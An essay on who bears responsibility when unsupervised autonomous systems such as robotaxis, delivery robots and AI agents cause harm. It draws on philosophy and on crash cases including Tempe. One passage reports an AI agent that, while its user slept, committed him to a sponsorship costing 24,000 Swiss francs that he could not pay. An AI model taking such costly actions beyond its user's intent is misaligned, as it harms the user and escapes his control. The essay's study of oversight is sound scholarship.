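# Responsibility for harm caused by unsupervised autonomous systems

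## What is a responsibility gap, and when is a system unsupervised?

When a machine that acts on its own injures someone, it can be unclear whether any person is to blame. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such cases since the early 2000s, mostly with driverless cars and self-targeting weapons in mind. Lately they have also considered AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps, such as sending messages or running code, without asking permission for each one. A common way to find a responsible person is to look for whoever was supervising the machine. Many machines now run without a supervisor, and it is an open question how much of the ordinary thinking about responsibility applies to them.

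Suppose a robotaxi turns into a side street at dusk. Its software misclassifies a cyclist as part of the background, and the car knocks her down and breaks her leg. In one version, there is a safety driver behind the wheel whose job is to watch the road and brake if the software makes a mistake. He can see the cyclist clearly for several seconds and does nothing. In the other version, everything else is the same, but the driver's seat is empty and nobody at the taxi company is watching the car.

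Some robotaxis carry a human supervisor and others don't. In London, Uber and the AI company Wayve have offered rides with a licensed safety driver aboard since 3 September 2026, according to Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

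Most people would readily hold the safety driver responsible for the cyclist's broken leg. If the car were empty, they would have to choose among people who were nowhere near the street, such as the managers who put the taxi on the road or the engineers who trained its software. Whether any of these people is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

### What "responsible" can mean

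The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a reckless captain whose ship sank. In the story, "responsibility" refers at different points to the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his liability (recounted on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011). Vincent (2011) used stories like this one to distinguish six concepts of responsibility in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*. Five senses of responsibility matter most for harm done by machines.

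A person can cause a harm, by playing a part in the events that led to it, without being to blame for it. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a careful laboratory scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles, and drops a glass tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her for them. If she had belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be to blame. That means reproach or punishment would be a fitting response, whether or not anybody punished her.

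Those affected by harm may also demand that a person explain and justify what happened, even before anyone has settled whether that person did wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this answerability. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing. As Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* points out, when a driver parks a borrowed car illegally, the ticket goes to the car's registered owner. Police can ticket a driverless car on the same basis, since its registered owner is a company. People also have duties to prevent harm, which exist before anything has gone wrong and often come with a role. Drivers, for example, have to guard against collisions because they are driving.

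In the collision involving the safety driver, these senses of responsibility apply to different parties. The software's error and the driver's inaction both caused the injury. The driver is to blame, at least on the facts given. He cannot tell the cyclist why the company sent out a car that misses cyclists at dusk, so the company owes that part of the explanation. The driver and the company both had a duty to prevent the crash, the driver by watching the road and the company by testing the car.

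In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets victims claim from the car's insurer without proving negligence, but only if the car was driving itself in a mode that nobody has to monitor. Because a safety driver's job is to monitor the car, Anthony Gold Solicitors suspect that the Act does not cover London's supervised taxis. If so, the cyclist might have a harder claim against a supervised taxi than against an unsupervised one, even though the supervised taxi had a culpable person inside.

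Most of this still holds without a driver. The software still caused the injury, the company still has its duties and owes an explanation, and the law can still require someone to pay. But it is no longer obvious who is to blame.

### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually hold that a person must meet two conditions to be blamed for an outcome, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). She must have had enough influence over the outcome (the control condition), and she must have foreseen it or been in a position where she should have (the knowledge condition).

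In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Most philosophers would reject this excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he never read the warning sign above the button.

The safety driver meets both conditions, because he could have braked and he saw the cyclist or should have. Nobody connected with the empty car had a comparable chance to prevent the collision, and nobody knew it was about to happen.

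A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004) and applied it to machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the gap into four kinds. Matthias mostly treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, so his gap included the question of who pays. Lauwaert and Oimann limit the term to blame, which is the better usage if an insurer can owe money for a harm that was nobody's fault, as with the empty taxi.

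Both conditions are open to dispute. On knowledge, philosophers disagree about how much a person has to foresee. Some require a belief that an outcome of exactly this kind, such as a broken arm, might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The two camps could well disagree about an example from Matthias, in which a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the apartment, and injures a small child. Its maker may have expected that somebody would trip over it one day without imagining that it would teach itself to gallop.

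The dispute about control is over when a person must have had it to be responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. The driver couldn't control the car then but did control the decision to drive, which they think is enough for responsibility. Basing blame for a later harm on an earlier choice is called tracing. Much of the disagreement about empty cars concerns how far tracing can extend.

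A responsibility gap arises when people feel that someone ought to be responsible for a harm, but nobody is. A hiker's death by lightning leaves no such gap, because nobody feels that someone ought to be responsible for it. Lauwaert and Oimann also exclude two kinds of case in which someone is to blame. If a pedestrian steps in chewing gum, the litterer is to blame but is long gone. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the blame was very hard to divide because so many people shared it. A crewman had gone to sleep and left doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

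### Who watches, who can step in, and who can stop it later

According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), human oversight is commonly understood to mean that at least one person supervises an AI system and typically has the authority to influence what it does. That authority is of little use if the person cannot see a problem coming or has no time to act. It is more informative to ask who watches the system while it acts, who can intervene in time to prevent harm, and who can stop or change it afterwards.

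*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes a related distinction between gates and switches. A gate is a person whose approval a system needs before it can produce any result, while a switch is a person who can override a system that would otherwise carry on. The paper classes supervisors as switches. It also separates three times at which people can make corrections. To correct a system in real time, people must be watching it and able to intervene. Periodic review can only improve decisions made after the one under review. People can also set limits in advance, but this counts as oversight only if they can revisit the limits once they see how the system behaves. Periodic review and revisable limits are both forms of the power to stop or change a system afterwards.

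Different answers to the three questions give four situations.

| Situation | Does anyone watch? | Can anyone intervene in time? | Can anyone stop or change it later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Robotaxi with a safety driver who has time to brake |
| Nominally supervised | Someone has the job | No | Usually | Emergency braking too fast for the person at the wheel |
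| Unsupervised | No | No | Yes, a known party | Delivery robot out on its own |
| Beyond recall | No | No | No, or nobody knows who could | Computer virus on the loose |

A system is still supervised when its supervisor does the job badly. The robotaxi in the story was supervised, even though its supervisor failed, because he could see what was happening and had time to intervene.

Supervision is nominal when someone has the job of supervising a system but nobody could do it. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. The vehicle falls into a hole, and with a sandstorm and radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, he could not have saved it. A driver is in much the same position when a car brakes automatically in an emergency, since, as Baum and Laux observe, the brake acts too quickly for real-time correction. *Don't blame me* (2026) raises the worry that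 overseers may become scapegoats when a system restricts what they can do and leaves them too little control.

A delivery robot in Tallinn is an example of an unsupervised system. On 26 October 2026 it crossed a street on a red light, a bus driver braked hard, and nine people were hurt, according to Xataka's *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin*. Starship, the robot's maker, said that an illuminated advertisement behind the signal had made the light hard to recognise, and that the robot had waited nearby for about ten minutes and sent an alert to the support team. Nobody stepped in before the bus braked, but a known company could move the robot off the road and correct the fault. Software can be in the same situation. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher, who reads the logs later and adjusts its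 instructions.

A company that can change a system may still fail to fix it. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times, most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished installing the fix, and in November 2026 the regulator opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

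A system that cannot be recalled lacks even that possibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI that causes harm, has no identifiable owner, and might keep operating for a long time without oversight. Computer viruses pose a similar, more familiar problem. Once copies have spread, the author usually cannot call them back, and often nobody knows who the author is.

The four labels apply to particular actions, so several can apply to one machine during a single trip. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for human confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and makes emergency stops by itself. Even a car without a driver may involve a person. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* reports that in Austin on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a school bus and its software queried a remote operator.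 The operator sent back wrong information, and the car then drove past the bus. Waymo says such staff offer context and suggestions while the software does all the driving. That manoeuvre still involved a human mistake, which it would not have if the software had misread the bus unaided.

### Autonomy is a separate matter

"Unsupervised" has another meaning in machine learning, where it describes training a program to find patterns in data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. The training method does not determine whether anyone watches the finished system. A program trained on labelled examples can still drive an empty car with nobody supervising it. The phrase "human in the loop" can cause similar confusion because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains, it has separate roots in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, the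 human may simply be someone whose feedback helps to train the model.

Autonomy is how much the machine decides, and supervision is what people can do about those decisions. The two versions of the collision show that supervision can change while autonomy stays fixed, since the same software makes the same decisions whether or not the driver's seat is empty. Autonomy can also change while supervision stays fixed. An old-fashioned lift only responds to its buttons, while the learning lifts that Matthias discusses use the traffic in an office tower to work out where to wait. Both run without an attendant, but the learning lifts decide much more.

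Some papers define autonomy so that a system cannot be both fully autonomous and supervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an agent at the highest level of autonomy performs every task without oversight or control, and more autonomy always means less external direction or oversight.

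This makes some sense in practice, because checking every step of an agent's work removes most of the benefit of having one. As a definition, though, it doesn't properly describe the London taxis, in which the software drives while a person sits ready to overrule it. The practical argument is still strong, and one of Matthias's examples makes it almost impossible to resist. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from tissue samples, intended for places with no experienced pathologist. Anyone who could send an expert to check each diagnosis would not need the program.

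## Why is responsibility easier to place when someone supervises?

Responsibility seems easier to place when someone supervises because a person close to the harm had the job of preventing it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) built a theory on this idea in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. He argued that automated cars and military robots act in partnership with people who set their goals and keep authority over them, rather than on their own, as worries about responsibility gaps assume. On his view, those people are responsible for the results.

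Nyholm was replying to Sparrow, among others. Sparrow had argued that programmers cannot fully control or predict what an autonomous weapon will do, and that the officers who send it into battle do not fully determine its choices, so blaming either would be unfair. He also thought punishing the weapon would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Nyholm objects that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone, because a person who knowingly uses a dangerous random device is responsible for what it does. He argues that people could lose responsibility only if the machine were itself a fairly independent agent, so he asks what kind of agent a car or a weapon is.

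### Four kinds of agent

Nyholm classifies agents by what they can do and sets aside questions about their intentions. An agent with basic agency pursues a goal and adapts to its surroundings. His example, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and drops them into a bucket. An agent with principled agency also respects rules while it pursues its goal, as a footballer does. An agent has supervised and deferential agency if, in addition, some authority watches over it and can stop it or take control, as a referee can stop a match. Responsible agency also involves other people, but on more equal terms. A responsible agent understands criticism and can either defend what it did or change its conduct, so it may disagree with its critics where a supervised agent would have to defer.

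An agent may have any of these abilities in a single domain, such as traffic. A self-driving car has basic agency in traffic because it uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to reach a destination. It also has principled agency because it follows the traffic rules. In Nyholm's view, it has supervisors too, either the person inside, who can take over, or the engineers who monitor and update the cars. But it lacks responsible agency because nobody can discuss with it whether it should have pulled out in front of a bus. The same is true of a military robot, which is supervised by commanding officers and engineers.

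A small child is in a similar position to the car, though a child can do many more things. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, since the game was the child's idea. Nyholm thinks that if the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to see that the job is done properly, the two are gardening together, even though the child does nearly all the raking. They are collaborating because the parent chose the goal and has authority over how the child pursues it.

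A self-driving car pursues goals that people give it. Its passenger chooses the destination, such as a grocery store, and designers and lawmakers have already set its goals on safety and traffic rules. Nyholm therefore thinks theories about how individuals answer for their own acts are the wrong ones to use. He instead compares the car and the people involved to a group in which some members have authority over others and only some can be responsible for anything.

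### Five cases and five questions

Nyholm tests the idea on five short cases. In the first, an adult and a child rob a bank together. The adult came up with the plan. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches and would start giving orders if necessary. Hardly anyone would hold the child responsible rather than the adult. Nyholm concludes that the partner who does the least can be the one responsible for the whole enterprise, if that partner started it, manages it and is a responsible agent.

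Nyholm discusses two cases modelled on car crashes in 2016. In May of that year, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. The company said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". In Nyholm's version, a person in the car supervises the driving and would take over if needed, and he considers that person responsible. He thinks this also leaves less room for retribution gaps, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a fitting target, though Roos de Jong has objected that such gaps remain. The other crash happened on 14 February, when a Google test car ran into a bus in Mountain View, California. Google accepted some responsibility and promised to update the software. In Nyholm's version, the car's makers monitor its performance and keep changing its hardware and software until it drives as they think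 it should, and he holds them mainly responsible.

The military robot cases have much the same structure. In one, the commanding officers set the robot's goals and will stop using it if it serves those goals badly, so the officers are responsible. In the other, the designers closely monitor whether the officers are satisfied and adjust the robot if they are not. Nyholm thinks there should be no real doubt that some of these officers and designers are responsible, and that the sensible question is which of them bears most of the responsibility.

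Only the adult in the bank and the person in the Tesla-like car are clearly able to step in while things are going wrong. Google's engineers, the officers and the weapon designers can change or shelve a machine after seeing how it behaves, but nothing in the descriptions requires them to be watching at the time. If supervision means being able to stop a machine in time, their machines may well be unsupervised.

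Nyholm can call them supervised because he uses the word very broadly. He quotes a 2012 report in which the US military's Defense Science Board told commanders that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree". In that sense, it is hard to find an unsupervised machine. This usage also fits poorly with his own definition, which requires an authority who can stop the agent or take control. An engineer who corrects a car's software after a crash could not have stopped the car from crashing.

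The bank robbery is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the adult hands over the gun, explains the plan and goes home, nobody is supervising the child, yet the adult is no less to blame, and perhaps more. That is surely because the adult wanted the bank robbed, whereas nobody at Google wanted its car to hit a bus. The child with the rake is a closer match to a car crash. Suppose the child swings it through a neighbour's window. If the parent was standing there, people would ask whether he saw it coming and had time to grab the rake. If he was indoors, they would ask whether it was sensible to leave that child alone with a rake. The parent may be at fault either way, but for different things.

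Where several people have some hold over a machine, Nyholm suggests asking five questions about them:

- Under whose supervision and control is the machine running?
- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it at the moment?
- Whose preferences does its behaviour follow?
- Who is better placed to observe what it actually does?
- Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

He adds that ownership and people's roles also matter. In his later book *Humans and Robots*, he kept this approach and the comparison with parents, and also considered who switches the technology on.

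Nyholm describes but does not resolve the hard case of a private car whose maker continues to monitor and update it. Suppose such a car scrapes a parked van while taking its owner to the grocery store, and the owner was supposed to be watching the road. The car was under the owner's supervision, and only the owner could have stopped it at that moment. It took the route the owner wanted but drove in the style the maker wanted. In Nyholm's terms, the traveller set the end and the company determined the means. The owner had the better view of that street, but the maker can see how all its cars behave, and only the maker understands the software in any depth.

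Some of the answers point to the owner and others to the company, and Nyholm does not say how much weight each question should have. One possible reading is that the owner is responsible for not braking, and the company for supplying a car that needed someone to brake.

The questions on Nyholm's list are easier to answer for the empty robotaxi, so a person who works through them will settle on a responsible party faster than for the private car with its owner inside. The company owns the robotaxi, decided how it drives, holds whatever data it records and understands the software. The only question that may have no answer is who could have stopped the car at that moment.

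### Working together or using a tool?

In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), Sebastian Köhler grants that the machines are supervised agents and that they cannot be responsible themselves, and he agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the bank robbery and in the two cars. But he denies that the people and the cars are doing anything together.

Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not walking together. Philosophers of action mostly agree that the missing ingredient is a shared intention, but not on what a shared intention is. For Margaret Gilbert, it involves commitments that each person can hold the other to, and Köhler points out that nothing incapable of having obligations could make them. John Searle treats the attitude "we intend" as a basic feature of living creatures, which excludes computers from the start. Köhler therefore turns to the theory that he thinks gives Nyholm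 his best chance, Michael Bratman's. In Köhler's statement of it, Anna and Ben have a shared intention to do something if they meet three conditions:

- Anna intends that they do it, and Ben intends that they do it.
- Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they both go, and that they get there partly because the other wants it too, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Their detailed plans have to be compatible, and each is ready to adjust to the other, for instance by helping with the luggage.

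A passenger in a self-driving car intends to use the car to get home. The car, if it intends anything, intends to drive to a certain address. Neither needs to intend that they drive home together. Köhler concludes that they do not act together on Bratman's theory, because its other two conditions build on that intention. He also considers whether a car and its passenger might act together as a soldier and an officer do. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's theory to groups with a chain of command, in which subordinates take orders into their own plans and both sides know it. But the members of these groups must still first intend to act together.

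Bratman's own writings make this less decisive than Köhler suggests. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary, so a pair who fail them might still be acting together in some other way. The earlier *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) limited his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, such as two people singing a duet. That excludes an orchestra with a conductor and all of Nyholm's collaborations, in which one party has authority over the other.

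Even so, it seems to be up to Nyholm to explain how a car can collaborate. He calls the ride a collaboration because somebody else set the car's goal and can overrule the car, but both are also true of a thermostat. Bratman mentions in passing that one person can sometimes control what another does, and can then simply intend that the other do it. A passenger and a car are more like that than like two friends travelling to Boston together.

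An AI agent that plans and converses looks more like a partner than a car does. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies Bratman's conditions to such agents and concludes that current ones only imitate shared planning. They adjust to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of a long conversation, and people often trust them more and check them less as a result.

Yao discusses a case from a March 2026 *New York Times* report in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had set the goal, as Nyholm's account requires, and could presumably have stopped the agent if he had been awake.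 But it is hard to describe the sponsorship as something the two of them did together, since he learned of it the next morning. Yao proposes that agents should have to get confirmation before any step that is costly or hard to undo, which would mean that someone supervises the agent for that decision.

Köhler proposes a simpler relation, in which people use these machines. He thinks this relation also explains the bank robbery, since the adult uses the child as an instrument. He observes that Nyholm's five questions are exactly the ones to ask when something goes wrong in the use of any instrument.

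### What trainers and users owe

People have long used agents that cannot be responsible for what they do, such as horses, cattle and guard dogs. People don't speak of a responsibility gap when a police dog bites the wrong person. According to *Principles into Practice*, which discusses military AI, the owner or handler has to account for an animal that "goes rogue", and the trainer or even the breeder may also face questions. The authorities may kill the dog to protect the public, but not to punish it.

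Köhler proposes duties for the trainers and users of working animals, and argues that the designers and users of AI have similar ones. He does not group these duties by when they apply, but doing so helps because a supervisor supervises only while the animal is working.

| Duty | Whose duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Train the animal well enough for the intended job | Trainer | Before use |
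| Reduce the danger and inform users of the risks | Trainer | Before use |
| Make sure that users know how to handle the animal | Trainer | Before use |
| Make sure that users will have reasonable control | Trainer | Before use, with effect during it |
| Learn the risks and check that the training suits the task | User | Before use |
| Avoid uses in which harm is too likely or too serious | User | Before use |
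| Do nothing that makes the animal more dangerous | User | Before and during use |
| Never set the animal on innocent people | User | During use |
| Keep the animal from harming bystanders | User | During use |

Köhler thinks the duties are stricter for AI than for dogs, because designers have more influence over a machine's make-up and behaviour than breeders have over a dog's, and users can assess the risks better. He doesn't think it matters that the machine is an agent. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine each have a five percent chance of hurting a bystander, it is equally wrong to use either.

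Defenders of responsibility gaps tend to argue that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. Köhler replies that this covers two situations. Sometimes people have no idea what the machine will do, as with a chess engine that plays better than any human. That is harmless in chess, but it would be reckless to use an armed robot that unpredictable. More often, people know roughly what the machine will do but cannot rule out an occasional harm, as with a well-trained attack dog. Users who knowingly take such a risk are often responsible if it goes badly, depending on the size of the risk and the seriousness of the harm. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler considers the harm an accident and sees no responsibility gap.

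Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that animals should not be a model for robots, including on questions of liability. They grant that people grow attached to both, but think the differences are too important. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) found some of their criticisms valid and others less so. The comparison also holds only as far as the handler controls the dog, and nobody has that control over an unsupervised machine.

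### Without the supervisor

Nyholm limits his questions about responsibility to machines that people control or can at least turn off, and that they can update or alter. He thinks it essential that cars and weapons be of this kind. Where people lose control of advanced robots, he accepts that there may be real responsibility gaps, and he leaves others to work out how to deal with them.

His example of such a gap is a robot that appears on a battlefield out of nowhere and starts fighting. The example isn't very helpful, because nobody built this robot, sent it there, gave it a goal or can stop it, and any of these could be the reason that nobody is responsible. A computer virus that its author can no longer control is a more helpful example, because somebody wrote it and released it. If the author is to blame for the damage, then losing control of a system is not enough by itself to produce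 a gap.

Köhler argues that if a machine is a supervised agent, its agency does not prevent its designers and users from being responsible for what it does. He relies on supervision to answer opponents who think that the machine's agency stops people from being responsible for the outcome, so his argument may not apply to unsupervised machines.

There are good reasons to think supervision does not make responsibility easier to place. Köhler derives his duties from how much control people have over an instrument, how risky its use is and how bad the results could be. He can assess all three when nobody is watching. An empty driver's seat does not make the taxi's software a more independent agent. Köhler also adopts Nyholm's broad use of "supervised", under which carmakers who merely update their cars count as supervisors. Some of the working animals he discusses are on their own for long stretches,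 too. A guard dog may spend the night alone in a yard, and a cat usually catches mice unsupervised.

Most of the duties in the table apply before use, so they still hold when nobody supervises. A taxi company can test its software and keep its cars out of places they handle badly, whether or not anyone will be sitting in them. Two duties change. The first is the duty to keep the system from harming bystanders. A dog handler does this largely by watching the dog and calling it back, but the owner of a guard dog has to do it in advance, with a fence. For a machine, the equivalent might be a speed limit, a restricted area or a cap on spending. The second is the trainer's duty to give users reasonable control, which is harder to meet because there may be no user in a position to exercise it. If neither a remote stop nor a tight enough limit is available, this duty becomes a reason not to release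 the machine at all. Once a system can't be recalled, nobody can make up for a failure in any of these duties by retraining it.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, comes close to holding people responsible for the release itself. He proposes that soldiers who use AI systems think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with combat assault dogs. He prefers this to the popular image of the centaur, half human and half horse, which obscures how much a machine may do without its human. A handler is responsible for the dog's mistakes because deciding when to take off the muzzle includes allowing for them. The handler makes that decision before the attack, and it remains the handler's own even if the dog then ignores every command. Wood also expects handlers to halt a strike that looks too dangerous, which they can do only while they still have some control.

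Wood also wants handlers to be involved from the training stage onwards, trying to trick the system into errors and afterwards helping to find out what went wrong, so that they learn when it is likely to fail. In his view, nobody can buy a trained dog and just expect it to obey. Wood is writing mainly about professionals, and a person who downloads an AI agent to book meetings doesn't know it this well. If a handler's responsibility depends on this familiarity, then most users of such agents are not handlers, and more of the responsibility falls on the developers who saw the system in training.

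Wood also describes a difference that makes releasing a machine a weightier decision than releasing a dog. A dog usually goes wrong on a particular occasion, out of fear or frenzy. An AI system's mistake may be a sign of a fault in the whole system, and if many machines run it over a network, the mistake can spread to all of them. A handler can hold back one dog, but a company that puts the same software into a thousand taxis makes a single decision for all of them, and a safety driver in one taxi can do little about the rest.

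Still, a supervisor makes blame easier to place. Suppose a taxi company tests its cars thoroughly, knows that a small risk remains and reasonably judges it acceptable. If the safety driver watches the cyclist for several seconds and does nothing, he has failed in his duty, however careful the company was. If the seat is empty, nobody has failed in a duty, and Köhler would presumably call the broken leg an accident. The company could then be blamed only if it was wrong to leave the seat empty, which depends partly on how often a person in that seat would have stopped the car.

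## Is the supervisor really to blame?

The safety driver in the story of the cyclist was easy to blame because he could see her and had time to brake. Few real cases are as clear. Other people usually have some control over the machine too, and the supervisor may have watched it for hours without incident before it goes wrong.

### When the answers point to different people

Nyholm's five questions are meant to pick out the people most responsible for what a machine does. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, accepts his view that cars do not act independently of people, but denies that finding those people settles who is responsible. Suppose one person can stop a car, another can update its software, a third is best placed to monitor it, and it drives the way a fourth prefers. Each question then has a clear answer,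 but the answer is a different person each time.

The objection applies to Nyholm's own example of the private car on its way to the grocery store. De Jong sees two partnerships in it, one between the traveller and the car and another between the programmers and the car. The traveller and the programmers have separate goals, and neither takes orders from the other. Two adults who plan a bank robbery are jointly responsible for it because they share a plan, but the traveller and the programmers share only the car. If it crashes halfway to the store because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time, it is hard to say which of them is to blame.

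The related problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a bad outcome that none of them directly caused or intended. De Jong thinks robots make this problem worse, because one robot can take part in several partnerships at once and several unconnected groups may have written its software.

De Jong also doubts that the total blame will match the harm, drawing on John Danaher's discussion of command responsibility, the rule that commanders answer for their subordinates' misdeeds. If senior managers had to answer for everything their cars did, people might find the punishment unfair after a crash that no manager could have anticipated. If the rule were less strict, the managers' blame might be far too small for the harm. Nyholm's approach seems to avoid this dilemma by spreading blame over everyone with some control over the car, but it works only if the small shares add up to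 the right total, and de Jong sees no assurance that they will.

This part of the objection assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, which isn't obvious. When two people rob a bank together, each is fully to blame. If ten people each make a small, understandable mistake, each may deserve only a little blame, even if the result is a death. People may still want a punishment that matches the death, but that is a retribution gap, and it doesn't show that anyone escaped blame they deserved.

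Someone may be to blame even if investigators cannot work out who did what, as in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, so that uncertainty alone is not a responsibility gap. De Jong's point about separate partnerships is harder to answer. If the traveller and the programmers each acted reasonably, and no shared plan makes either answerable for the other's part, then nobody may be to blame, even though we know who they are and the traveller was in the car.

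### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat at the wheel. Her job was to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

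The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

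The software did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second after that, because braking hard for false alarms was itself dangerous and the operator was there to take over. It gave her no signal when this second began. When the second ended, braking within the limit Uber had set could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

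We can work out from these figures how much room she had. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, and police tests showed that it could slow by about 9 metres per second every second. Its braking distance was the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, which is 400 / 18, or about 22 metres.

| Moment | Seconds before impact | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
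|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects Herzberg | 5.6 | 107 m | 22 m |
| Car comes out of a curve onto a straight stretch | 3.9 | 74 m | 22 m |
| Software calculates a collision | 1.2 | 22 m | 21 m |
| Vasquez looks up at the road | About 1 | 18 m | 20 m |
| Alarm sounds | 0.2 | 4 m | 18 m |

The first two distances left come from the NTSB, and the others follow from the speeds the car recorded. The stopping distances assume immediate full braking, with no driver reaction time.

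Even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of the curve, because drivers tend to look along a bend rather than beyond the lane. From there the car had 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, before it had to be braking hard. The NTSB's figure is 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the whole time the car needs to stop. This is cautious, because a braking car travels less far in that time than one at full speed. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. When Vasquez looked up, even instant braking could not have stopped the car in time.

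The car was therefore fully supervised, since a person in that seat could have seen Herzberg and stopped. Tempe is a useful test because if it is unclear how far to blame a supervisor who had enough time to react, it will be no clearer when the supervisor had less.

### Why attention fails

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez looked. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 percent of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap of the same route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

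The NTSB also called this apparent neglect a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine poorly because it rarely fails. Researchers have found the effect in air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and aviation crashes. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable machine can make its supervisor worse at catching them. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber expected its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake in case of an emergency, though emergencies were rare.

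A supervisor can also learn to rely on alerts that may come too late. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because its self-driving system was disengaging, and Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later. An operator who has had such a warning may come to wait for the next one, but the alarm before the crash sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Whether she is to blame depends on why she was looking down. Nobody can keep their attention from drifting over a long, uneventful shift just by deciding to. If her attention only drifted, she had little control over the lapse, which could be traced mainly to her choice to take the job. But phone records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the camera shows her placing a phone in the console before she set off. Someone who chooses to watch a programme while supervising a car is to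 blame for that choice, even if she later becomes too absorbed to notice the danger.

Her lawyers disputed this account, saying that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Five seconds is a long time to look away from the road for any reason, but if the lawyers were right, her lapse was less serious, and part of the distraction came from her employer.

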